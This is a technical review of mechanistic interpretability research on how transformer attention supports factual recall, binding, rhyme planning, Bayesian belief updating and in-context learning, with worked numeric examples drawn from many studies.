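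For most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the necessary layers were few and not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually deeper and longer. Like backup heads, these alternatives can cause ablation to miss a layer's role. Hochman and colleagues treated each layer as a unit, so their result doesn't separate the contributions of attention and MLP layers.

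In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied how information about the relation reaches the last position in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They trained probes to tell five relations apart, using five examples of each. The probes were right about 90% of the time when given the separate outputs of the attention heads, and about 65% of the time when given only what the heads took from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the text. But 65% is far above the 20% expected by chance, so the subject's contribution also carries some information about the relation. The heads may be selecting relevant facts, or different relations may just tend to involve different kinds of subject.

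Of the older accounts, matching explains how the last position finds the subject, but not where "Apple" comes from, which isn't in the prompt and so can't be copied from it. The memory account correctly predicts that a cue will retrieve something stored, although in GPT-2 and GPT-J much of the recall happens in MLP layers before attention fetches the result. The constraint account predicts that the completion will fit both the subject and the relation, but not that separate heads will supply the two contributions, or that subject heads will raise the score of "basketball" in answer to a question about countries.

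### Finding the right partner in a list

When the answer is in the prompt, the model has to work out which words belong together. Suppose a prompt lists who loves what (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea) and asks what Tim loves. Earlier studies concluded that models find the position of Tim's pair in the list, the fourth, and fetch the item there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models combine this positional mechanism with two others. The lexical mechanism retrieves the item paired with "Tim", and the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

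On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to "tea". To tell them apart, the researchers wrote a second prompt in which they rearranged the pairs (Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea) and asked what Ann loves. They took the vector at this prompt's last position, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the first prompt.

| What the patched vector tells the model to find | Answer in the first prompt |
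|---|---|
| The item in the second pair (positional) | jam |
| The item paired with Ann (lexical) | ale |
| The item "pie" (reflexive) | pie |

They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks of this kind, and two of those models on all ten tasks. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many of the other answers came from groups near the correct position.

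The other two mechanisms help there, and the causal mask affects which one the model can use. "Tea" comes after "Tim", so its vector can store information about Tim for a later question to match. The vector for "Tim" can't store information about "tea", so the model relies on the reflexive pointer when asked who loves tea.

A sum of three terms predicts the results of these patches well:

score of item i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

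Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The curve's width σ varies with the place in the list, as do w_lex and w_ref. For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A purely positional rule scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

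However, the mechanisms do interact. When the lexical and positional mechanisms select nearby places, the lexical contribution grows and the positional one shrinks. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms select nearby places, the reflexive one suppresses the lexical one. The formula scores highly without including these effects, which shows that they are small on average.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became very imprecise in the first half of the list. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

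A matching account predicts the lexical mechanism but not the tendency to pick an item from a neighbouring group. An associative memory could produce such errors if neighbouring groups have similar keys. A constraint account allows several clues to add up, but on ordinary prompts these clues all select the same item, so the researchers had to create a conflict between them by patching.

### Looking back for an answer

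*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar process in stories where two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For instance, Bob fills one with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to say what Carla believes is in a container.

In a process called a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later position that needs the payload. The pointer helps form that position's query and the address helps form the earlier position's key, so the query matches the key and attention copies the payload to the later position. An induction head has only half of this arrangement, because it copies information about a token to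 the next position but doesn't make a second copy where the token reappears.

The model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and the vector at "coffee" holds the labels of Carla and her container. The model answers a question about them with two lookbacks. The first matches those labels and retrieves the drink's own label, "second". The next uses that label as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

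To test this in Llama 3 70B, the researchers wrote another story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, so the answer became "tea", the first drink. They then patched the vector at the last position of this story into the original one. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", because by then it had already retrieved the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer". This is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories, so the patch must have carried the label "first". I think this is among the best evidence in the section, since few other explanations would have predicted "beer".

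When a sentence says that one character can see the other's actions, a third lookback retrieves information about the observed character and adds it to what the observer knows.

The experiments used 80 examples at a time, all of which the model answered correctly, and every story had two characters. Labels such as "first" and "second" are positional, so the results from longer lists give reason to doubt that this method would work as well for 20 characters. The researchers patched the residual stream, which shows where the information is but not how much of the processing MLP layers do between lookbacks.

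### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the second line had to both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense. A model could improvise such a line by writing most of it before choosing a final word that fits.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude often chose the second line's rhyming word before writing that line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and features for the sound at the end of the first line had helped activate them.

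*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the main interventions. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, one position at a time. This changed the final word only at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too. With "rabbit" suppressed, for example, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

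Their attribution graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they could not show how information about the rhyme reached the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found attention heads in Gemma 3 27B that carry this information. They took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the vector at one prompt's line break with the vector from the other's. The second line then rhymed with the other prompt's first line up to 63% of the time. Patching only the information that five heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, while patching MLP outputs at the line break had no effect. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts.

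The same patch did almost nothing in the 13 other models tested, including Llama 3.1 70B. In most of them, changing the vector at the rhyme word itself did change the rhyme, so they still relied on that word while writing the second line. Probes could also decode the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, even though those models made little use of the information there.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models instead retrieve the rhyming sound as the second line nears its end. Features for "near the end of a line" cause attention to retrieve it from the end of the first line. In the larger models, steering that sound changed the rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Qwen3 14B does prepare for a later word over shorter distances. To complete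 "Someone who handles financial records is", it activates features for "accountant", which make it more likely to write "an" than "a".

*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a test for this kind of preparation. The test removes the last word of a finished line and has the model supply it again without seeing the first line. If the model produces the right rhyme, the earlier words in the line must have prepared for it.

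Jacopin tried Anthropic's intervention on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and it worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. When he steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. Random directions also had most of their effect at the end of the prompt, so finding one effective position is weak evidence of planning. This can't explain the result in Claude, where the effective position was several words before the rhyme. Jacopin regards his results as limiting where the finding applies rather than refuting it, partly because he had to find features by a different method.

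A matching account explains how attention finds the end of the first line, but not where "rabbit" comes from, since the word isn't in the prompt. A memory account can explain how the model knows which words rhyme, but not why it activates one of them several words before writing it. The constraint account does best here, because it predicts that the last word should fit both the rhyme and the meaning, and that the words before it should adapt to it. But the influence runs only from the plan to the line, because the causal mask prevents later words from changing what the model stored at the line break.

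### Can any sum be called constraint satisfaction?

There is an obvious objection to counting these cases in favour of the constraint account. Let cₖ(t) be what component k adds to the logit of token t, and define

E(t) = −Σₖ cₖ(t)

The most likely token is then always the one with the lowest E. If we call each component a constraint, that token is the one that best satisfies the constraints. The logits of any transformer are a sum of contributions (after allowing for the final rescaling), so this account fits even an untrained transformer that outputs nonsense, and no completion could be evidence against it.

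The objection holds for that version. A constraint account is testable only if it specifies the constraints before anyone looks at the completion and predicts what happens when one is missing. In the basketball example, removing the subject's contribution should leave basketball and football tied, while removing the relation's contribution should leave basketball and Ohio tied. A model that had memorised one answer for each combination of subject and relation would have no separate contributions to remove, so it should not show this pattern.

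The additive account of factual recall is more useful than the general claim about constraints because evidence could show it to be false. For recall to count as additive, Chughtai and colleagues require that several components independently raise the score of the right answer, that they differ in which other tokens they raise, and that they perform better together than separately. Two heads that raise exactly the same tokens don't meet these requirements, and neither does a single head that looks up the answer directly.

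Meeting these conditions is not enough to establish the stronger theory, in which the constraints adjust to one another until the network settles, because two contributions can add up without affecting each other. The interactions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found are closer to what that theory requires, but they could also come from the competition between scores in softmax. Researchers could test this by holding the attention weights fixed and checking whether the mechanisms still boost and suppress each other.

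## Does attention update beliefs by Bayes' rule?

When two components add to a token's logit, their effects on its probability multiply. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, also multiplies probabilities, and many researchers have described transformers as approximately Bayesian. On this account, a model uses the text so far as evidence to infer what produced it, such as the author, topic or task, and predicts the next token from that inference.

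### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps flipping it. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. The first three flips are heads, heads, tails.

The first coin would produce this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Bayes' rule multiplies each number by the prior probability of that coin, here 0.5 for both, and divides by the total. The posterior probability of the first coin is therefore 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063), or 0.67. The best prediction for the next flip averages over the coins:

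P(heads) = 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.635

The 0.635 probability of heads is an average of the two coins' probabilities, weighted by how likely each coin is to be the one flipped, and it matches neither coin's own probability. A good predictor therefore needs a belief about which coin is being flipped. In Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, the examples in a prompt correspond to the flips and the task corresponds to the coin.

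### Where the resemblance to attention stops

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The summed log-evidence is ln 0.128 = −2.056 for the first coin and ln 0.063 = −2.765 for the second. Applying softmax to these two scores gives 0.67 and 0.33, and averaging the values 0.8 and 0.3 with those weights gives 0.635. An attention head could therefore do this calculation if it had one position for each coin and its scores were the summed log-evidence.

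But the positions in the prompt are flips, so softmax divides attention among the flips, whereas Bayes' rule divides probability among the coins. Each attention score also comes from comparing one query with one key, while the log-evidence is a sum over all the flips.

A head could also help by averaging the evidence from the flips. Suppose its value is ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.981 at each heads and ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.253 at each tails. If it attends equally to the three flips, it writes the average value, 0.236. A later layer can multiply this by the number of flips to get 0.709, and a sigmoid turns that into a belief of 0.67. In this design, the attention weights carry no information about which coin it is, and the model computes the belief only after attention has finished.

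*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives conditions under which the attention weights themselves are a posterior. It assumes that each query was produced by choosing one position and adding Gaussian noise to its key. The posterior is the probability that each position was the one chosen, given the query. It equals the attention weights exactly if the noise has variance √d and the prior for each position is proportional to exp(‖k‖²/2√d), where k is its key. For the "Cats chase mice" head in the first section, the priors are 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36, and Bayes' rule turns them into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which are the head's attention weights.

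That head was an invented example, though, and the construction works for any queries and keys, including those of an untrained model, so it can't be evidence about what training produces. The belief is also about which position matches the query, and knowing that isn't necessarily enough to infer which coin, author or task produced the text.

Chedid doesn't claim otherwise, and says the assumptions may not hold for trained heads. The paper is more useful for its distinction between estimating something well and predicting the next token well. Attention averages vectors before later layers turn them into probabilities, whereas Bayesian prediction averages the probabilities. For the two coins, converting the weighted average of the logits of heads (1.386 and −0.847) to a probability gives 0.657, while the Bayesian prediction is 0.635.

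Averaging can also destroy information. A summary of a text is "predictively sufficient" if seeing the full text would not improve the prediction. For the coins, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another, and the two contexts are equally likely, but the model represents both with the same vector. Its best prediction for both is then 0.5, which makes its average loss 0.368 nats higher than if it predicted the true probabilities. No later layer can undo this increase, and a final layer that predicts 0.6 instead of 0.5 adds another 0.020 nats.

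The paper has no experiments. Chedid states that guarantees for ideal Bayesian predictors, or for in-context learning under particular statistical assumptions, don't automatically apply to full language models, and that an extra layer doesn't automatically perform another Bayesian update.

### Belief states in the residual stream

The coin stays the same from flip to flip, but what produces a text can change as it goes along. A hidden Markov model is a simple source of this kind, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. After each token x, an ideal predictor updates its belief state like this:

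new belief in state j = Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(emit x and move to j, from i), divided by the total over all j

Next-token probabilities alone are not enough to track such a source. Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, and a reader starts at an unknown point. After "01", the random digit must come next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is one half in both cases, but if a 0 does appear, the digit following it must be 0 after "01" and 1 after "10".

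Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers trained only to predict the next token. Their first data source had three hidden states, so each belief is a set of three probabilities that can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs of an ideal predictor form a fractal there. A linear regression from the model's 64-number residual stream to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal, and still did so when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

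A second source emitted two random bits and then a bit determined by both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the belief states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95), but not distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). The model therefore represented distinctions that affect later tokens but not the next one.

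This kind of regression is a probe, so it shows that the beliefs are present, but Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the model has a circuit for updating them. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Their sources had at most five hidden states. Natural language would need more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could hold its beliefs only in compressed form.

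### How attention adds up the evidence

Exact updating is recursive, because each belief depends on the one before it, but an attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer could do instead:

belief after attention = prior + Σₛ [P(current state, given only token s) − prior]

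Each earlier token contributes a correction, calculated as if that token were the only evidence. In the two-coin example, each heads adds 0.227 to the probability of the first coin and each tails subtracts 0.278. After heads, heads, tails, the estimate is 0.677, close to the exact 0.670. After five heads in a row it would be 1.64, which is too large to be a probability, so a later layer has to correct it.

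The researchers trained one-layer transformers on a family of three-state sources like the first one above. The attention head wrote vectors that pointed towards the corners of the belief triangle, with one corner for each token. The attention weights depended on distance and hardly at all on the tokens. They fell with distance at the rate at which old evidence becomes less informative. If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the theory gives a token n steps back a weight proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, the factors are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 for tokens one, two and three steps back. The MLP layer then adjusted the result to closely match the exact beliefs.

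The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is above 1/3. In that range, the source's current state is less likely to come next than either of the other two. Evidence that the source is in a state now therefore counts against that state one step later and for it two steps later. The required weights alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head did learn an incomplete version and predicted worse. In models with two heads, the heads learned to write in opposite directions, one covering odd distances and the other even distances.

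This is the best evidence so far that attention carries out part of a Bayesian update, because the theory specified the weights, the vectors and the number of heads. It also conflicts with the idea that the weights are beliefs, since here they only discount old tokens. The match was closest when tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state, and all the models had a single layer. Induction heads, which attend based on content, show that attention that ignores content isn't the general pattern in language models.

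### Exact posteriors in small transformers

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested deeper models on tasks with known posteriors. In one task, each sequence revealed a new pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so a model can't memorise them. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain equally likely, so the model's uncertainty about the next output should be exactly 2 bits. In another task, each sequence began with a description of a new five-state hidden Markov model, which generated the rest of the sequence.

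The best transformers, with about 2.7 million parameters, were off by an average of 0.003 bits on the pairings and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models. The transformer for the hidden Markov models had trained on sequences of 20 observations. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 bits at 50, with no jump at 20, which suggests that it had learned a general procedure.

Agarwal and colleagues divide Bayesian inference into three operations: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving an earlier item by its content. They compared transformers with other kinds of network on one task for each operation. LSTMs and Mamba models carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The first two columns give the average error in bits.

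| | Pairings | Hidden Markov models | Recall from 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP only | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The transformer in this comparison had about as many parameters as the best one, but its error on hidden Markov models was about 650 times larger. The researchers say that the better model was optimised for the task. Its low error therefore shows what a transformer can achieve, but would be a poor guide to what one typically learns.

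The results on two of the three tasks also fit simpler accounts. To match the posterior on pairings, a model only has to lower the logits of outputs it has already seen, much as negative name mover heads lower the logits of names. Recall is matching and copying, and involves no uncertainty. Only the hidden Markov task really tests belief updating, and Mamba did better on it than the transformer.

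### Large models and the order of examples

The order of flips from one coin doesn't matter. An ideal predictor for such data must therefore have the martingale property, which means that adding imagined flips to the data does not change its prediction on average. After heads, heads, tails, the probability of heads is 0.635. An imagined heads raises this to 0.722, and an imagined tails lowers it to 0.484. Weighted by how likely each imagined flip is, the two average 0.635.

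In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models such as Llama-2-7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 a series of coin flips, had them generate more, and tested whether the results were consistent with Bayesian updating. After seeing 50 flips, most models passed when generating 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. They failed more often when generating 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from Bayesian behavior on a task about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

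The failures on long runs are the weaker part of this evidence because, as the researchers note, small errors accumulate. A model that errs on 1% of steps has a 22% chance of erring at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers therefore concentrated on short runs, where the failures on bell curves and symptoms occurred.

The test rules out exact Bayesian inference only for data whose order is irrelevant. Order usually matters in text, so it makes sense for a model to give some probability to streaks and trends even in a list of flips. A Bayesian predictor that does the same would fail the test too. The ideal predictor for a hidden Markov model also depends on order.

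Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often start with a biased prior about the coin but broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips. They attribute most of the error to this prior. The flips also influenced the models more than explicit statements about the coin's bias.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the martingale tests and ask how much the failure costs. They prove that

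average loss with one order = loss of the prediction averaged over orders + cost of depending on order

where both losses are relative to the ideal Bayesian predictor and the last term is never negative. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011.

But by that point, using the observed frequency of heads would do about as well. Short sequences distinguish the two methods better. After four heads, for example, the observed frequency gives tails a probability of zero, while a Bayesian predictor still allows for it. With four flips, the 7B model's prediction, averaged over orders, was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency.

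Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order dependence to position signals. Restarting the position numbers within each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 and made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But the model needs these signals, which cause errors on coins, for tasks that depend on which example came first. On such a task, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

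How researchers ask the question also seems to matter. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models one coin flip per turn for 100 turns and asked them to predict the next. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' often moved too far towards 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.745 under a uniform prior. But the best guess for the next flip is "heads", so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be giving that guess instead of its estimate of the probability.

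### Bayesian predictions without Bayesian attention

Training can explain why a model behaves in a Bayesian way, whatever mechanism it uses. Agarwal and colleagues restate the standard result that, if a model trains on a mixture of tasks and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave the right answer, the Bayesian prediction for that mixture gives the lowest possible average loss. This holds for any architecture. A model that comes close to the Bayesian answer has trained well, but it need not have used attention. Mamba, which has no attention, came close on the hidden Markov task.

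In Agarwal and colleagues' transformers, attention seemed mainly to fetch information. They used probes to read the correct amount of uncertainty before and after each sublayer, and report that the MLP layers improved the reading most. But their description of the plotted results contradicts itself about which direction counts as an improvement, so their ablation is better evidence. It showed that late attention was unnecessary at the training length of 20 observations but essential for longer sequences. A model trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, 0.56 bits at 30, and 1.79 bits at 50.

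In Qwen2.5-7B, Chlon and colleagues could read the number of coin flips that had come up heads from the residual stream almost perfectly. They copied the activations along a small set of directions from a prompt with one count into a prompt with another. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference in logits, while random directions restored none. The model therefore uses the count, and attention must have helped to gather it, since the flips are at other positions. The experiment doesn't show which layers turn the count into a probability.

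Gupta and colleagues also report that the amount of attention had a negligible effect on the models' Bayesian inference. That would be surprising if attention weights were posterior probabilities, but less so if the value vectors carry the evidence, because every flip of the same coin should count equally, whichever coin it is.

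## Does attention fit a model to the examples in the prompt?

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it will usually answer "slow". The Bayesian account describes how good such predictions should be, but many procedures could produce them. A single attention head can carry out either of two candidate procedures from statistics. It can average the answers to similar examples, or it can fit a line to the examples by gradient descent.

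### Averaging the answers

Suppose the prompt pairs the input 1 with the answer 2 and the input 2 with the answer 4, then ends with the input 3. Anyone who spots the doubling rule will answer 6.

Kernel smoothing instead averages the known answers, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the new one. A function k, called the kernel, measures the resemblance:

prediction = Σᵢ k(query, inputᵢ) × answerᵢ / Σᵢ k(query, inputᵢ)

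Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that softmax attention has this form, where k is e raised to the attention score. If the keys are the inputs and the values are the answers, the query 3 gets scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The weights are 0.047 and 0.953, and the head predicts 3.9.

Changing the scores can't push the prediction above 4, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it. An output matrix could scale 3.9 up to 6, but it would scale every other prediction by the same factor. The limit applies only to a single head, since a second head that subtracts its output could also take the layer's total out of range.

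Averaging does better when the examples don't fall on a line. If the prompt also includes an example with input 3 and answer 0, softmax attention predicts 0.19 for a query of 3, while the best straight line through the origin predicts 2.1.

Attention is an unusual kernel smoother because a dot product depends on the size of the inputs as well as their closeness. If the example inputs are 1 and 2, a query of 1 matches the first exactly, but the scores are 1 and 2, so the second example gets 73% of the weight. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) adds that attention learns its measure of similarity from the answers, whereas the standard kernel smoother uses only the distance between inputs. The kernel also doesn't have to be symmetric, although Tsai and colleagues found that symmetric kernels worked about as well for translation and text prediction.

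*Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any kernel in a very broad class, including asymmetric ones. The kernel account therefore predicts little about a completion unless we know which kernel a head has learned.

### Taking a gradient step

Now fit the line y = wx to the same two examples, starting from w = 0. Half the summed squared error is

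L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 its gradient is −Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ = −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3.

An attention head without softmax can do the same calculation. This is called linear attention, and it multiplies each value by its raw score:

0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3

The results match because both methods compute the rate times Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ times the query. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved the general version, in which inputs and answers are vectors and w is a matrix.

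In their construction, the layer also subtracts its predictions from the answers at the example positions, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The next layer uses these errors to take a second step, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A third step raises it to 5.25, and with more layers the prediction approaches 6.

Linear attention can therefore predict values outside the range of the example answers, but it can also overshoot. Doubling both inputs and both answers would leave the true slope at 2, but the first step would give w = 4. Adding the example (3, 6) to the original two would give w = 2.8, because the sum grows with every example. Linear attention also can't fit a curve by itself, but MLP layers can help by transforming the inputs first. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models that fitted sine waves this way.

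### What small models learn from lines

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so researchers train small models to see what the models learn. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses prompts that each have their own randomly drawn linear rule with 20 input numbers. Each prompt gives the model some inputs with their answers, then a new input to answer. The best possible method for this task is least squares, which finds the rule with the smallest total squared error.

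Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on similar prompts, with ten input numbers and ten examples. Its loss matched that of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the researchers made the inputs larger than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together, as the overshooting example suggests. This evidence is unusually strong because the match covers the weights and the errors as well as the normal outputs.

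Deeper models no longer matched plain gradient descent and did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe these models with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, to account for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Models with softmax attention matched the construction less well.

Unlike ordinary text, all these prompts had each input and its answer in a single token. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model did only as well as one gradient step. Its first layer had learned to combine neighbouring tokens, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

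In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained fuller transformers, with softmax and MLP layers, on rules with eight input numbers. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

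Their 16-layer model also matched least squares when there were too few examples to determine the rule. Many rules then fit the examples perfectly, and the model, like standard least squares, behaved as if it had chosen the one with the smallest weights. Averaging the answers of the three nearest examples matched the model's predictions much less well, even when closer examples counted for more. So a transformer whose heads each compute a weighted average can, as a whole, do something quite different from averaging.

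However, different algorithms can give the same output on some examples, so outputs may not show which algorithm a model uses. On the two original examples, ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives w = 10/(5 + 5) = 1 and predicts 3, the same as the gradient step. If we double the inputs and answers in those examples, ridge regression predicts 4.8 and the gradient step predicts 12.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on models that had learned rules with four input numbers. The probes could recover Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12, the order in which one would calculate them. But the researchers didn't alter either quantity to see whether the prediction would change too.

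Researchers still disagree about the deeper models. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), whose proof *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises, proves that the best single layer takes a preconditioned step, which rescales the gradient to suit the typical spread of the inputs. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers instead use a second-order method, which calculates the curvature of the loss from the examples themselves. On the two examples, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5. Dividing the gradient by 5 gives w = 2, so one full second-order step reaches 6.

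### The objection from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that none of this shows what language models do. Researchers trained the toy models only on lists of inputs and answers from one family of rules, then tested them on the same family. Language models train on ordinary text and develop the ability to learn from examples without anyone training for it directly.

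I think this is their best argument. They also compare weights. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only the product of the two matrices matters, and many pairs of dense matrices have the same product. A model can also store inputs and answers along any directions in the residual stream, which would fill in the zeros of the product too. So the comparison rules out the construction as written, but not an equivalent one with dense weights.

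Shen and colleagues also point out that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas LLaMA-7B's output depends on the order. The result of a method that updates after each example depends on order too. With examples (1, 2) and (2, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, such a method ends with w = 0.12 in that order and w = 0.20 in the reverse order. Shen and colleagues also tested this kind of method by fine-tuning the model, and found that order affected learning from the prompt more than it affected fine-tuning.

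That is good evidence against exact equivalence but weaker evidence against an approximate version, because a model could take something like a gradient step and still be influenced by position. In the coin-flip experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, position signals accounted for much of the dependence on order.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples that they put in its prompt. The fine-tuned models were usually less accurate than the prompted model. With eight examples, their accuracy on four classification tasks was between 0.36 and 0.49, and it took 512 examples to raise it to between 0.65 and 0.75. Their ten most likely tokens also overlapped little with those of the prompted model.

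However, the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples and changed either the whole model or one layer's value matrix. Under the gradient account, the transformer takes only a few steps on a simple model held in its activations, with a learning rate that pretraining has already tuned. Most pairs of fine-tuned models also overlapped little with each other, so a low overlap is weak evidence about whether the prompted model used gradients. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for the hidden model, and that the claim they tested, equivalence for any pretrained transformer and any task, may be too strong.

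Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from examples in the prompt. So far, the evidence for gradient descent comes from models trained to do regression, and the evidence against it in language models mostly rules out literal versions of the idea.

### Regression in every attention layer

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) puts both accounts in one framework. It treats the keys and values at earlier positions as a small dataset. A layer fits a function that predicts the values from the keys, then applies this function to the query. Layers can differ in how they weight the data, what kind of function they fit, and how they fit it. The table applies five of these layers to the original two examples, with a rate of 0.1 for the two layers that take gradient steps.

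| Layer | What it fits | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | a line through the origin, with one gradient step on all the examples | 3 |
| DeltaNet | the same line, with one gradient step per example | 2.8 |
| Least-squares layer | the same line, solved exactly | 6 |
| Softmax attention | a constant, with more weight on examples that match the query | 3.9 |
| Local linear version of softmax attention | a line, with the same weights | 6 |

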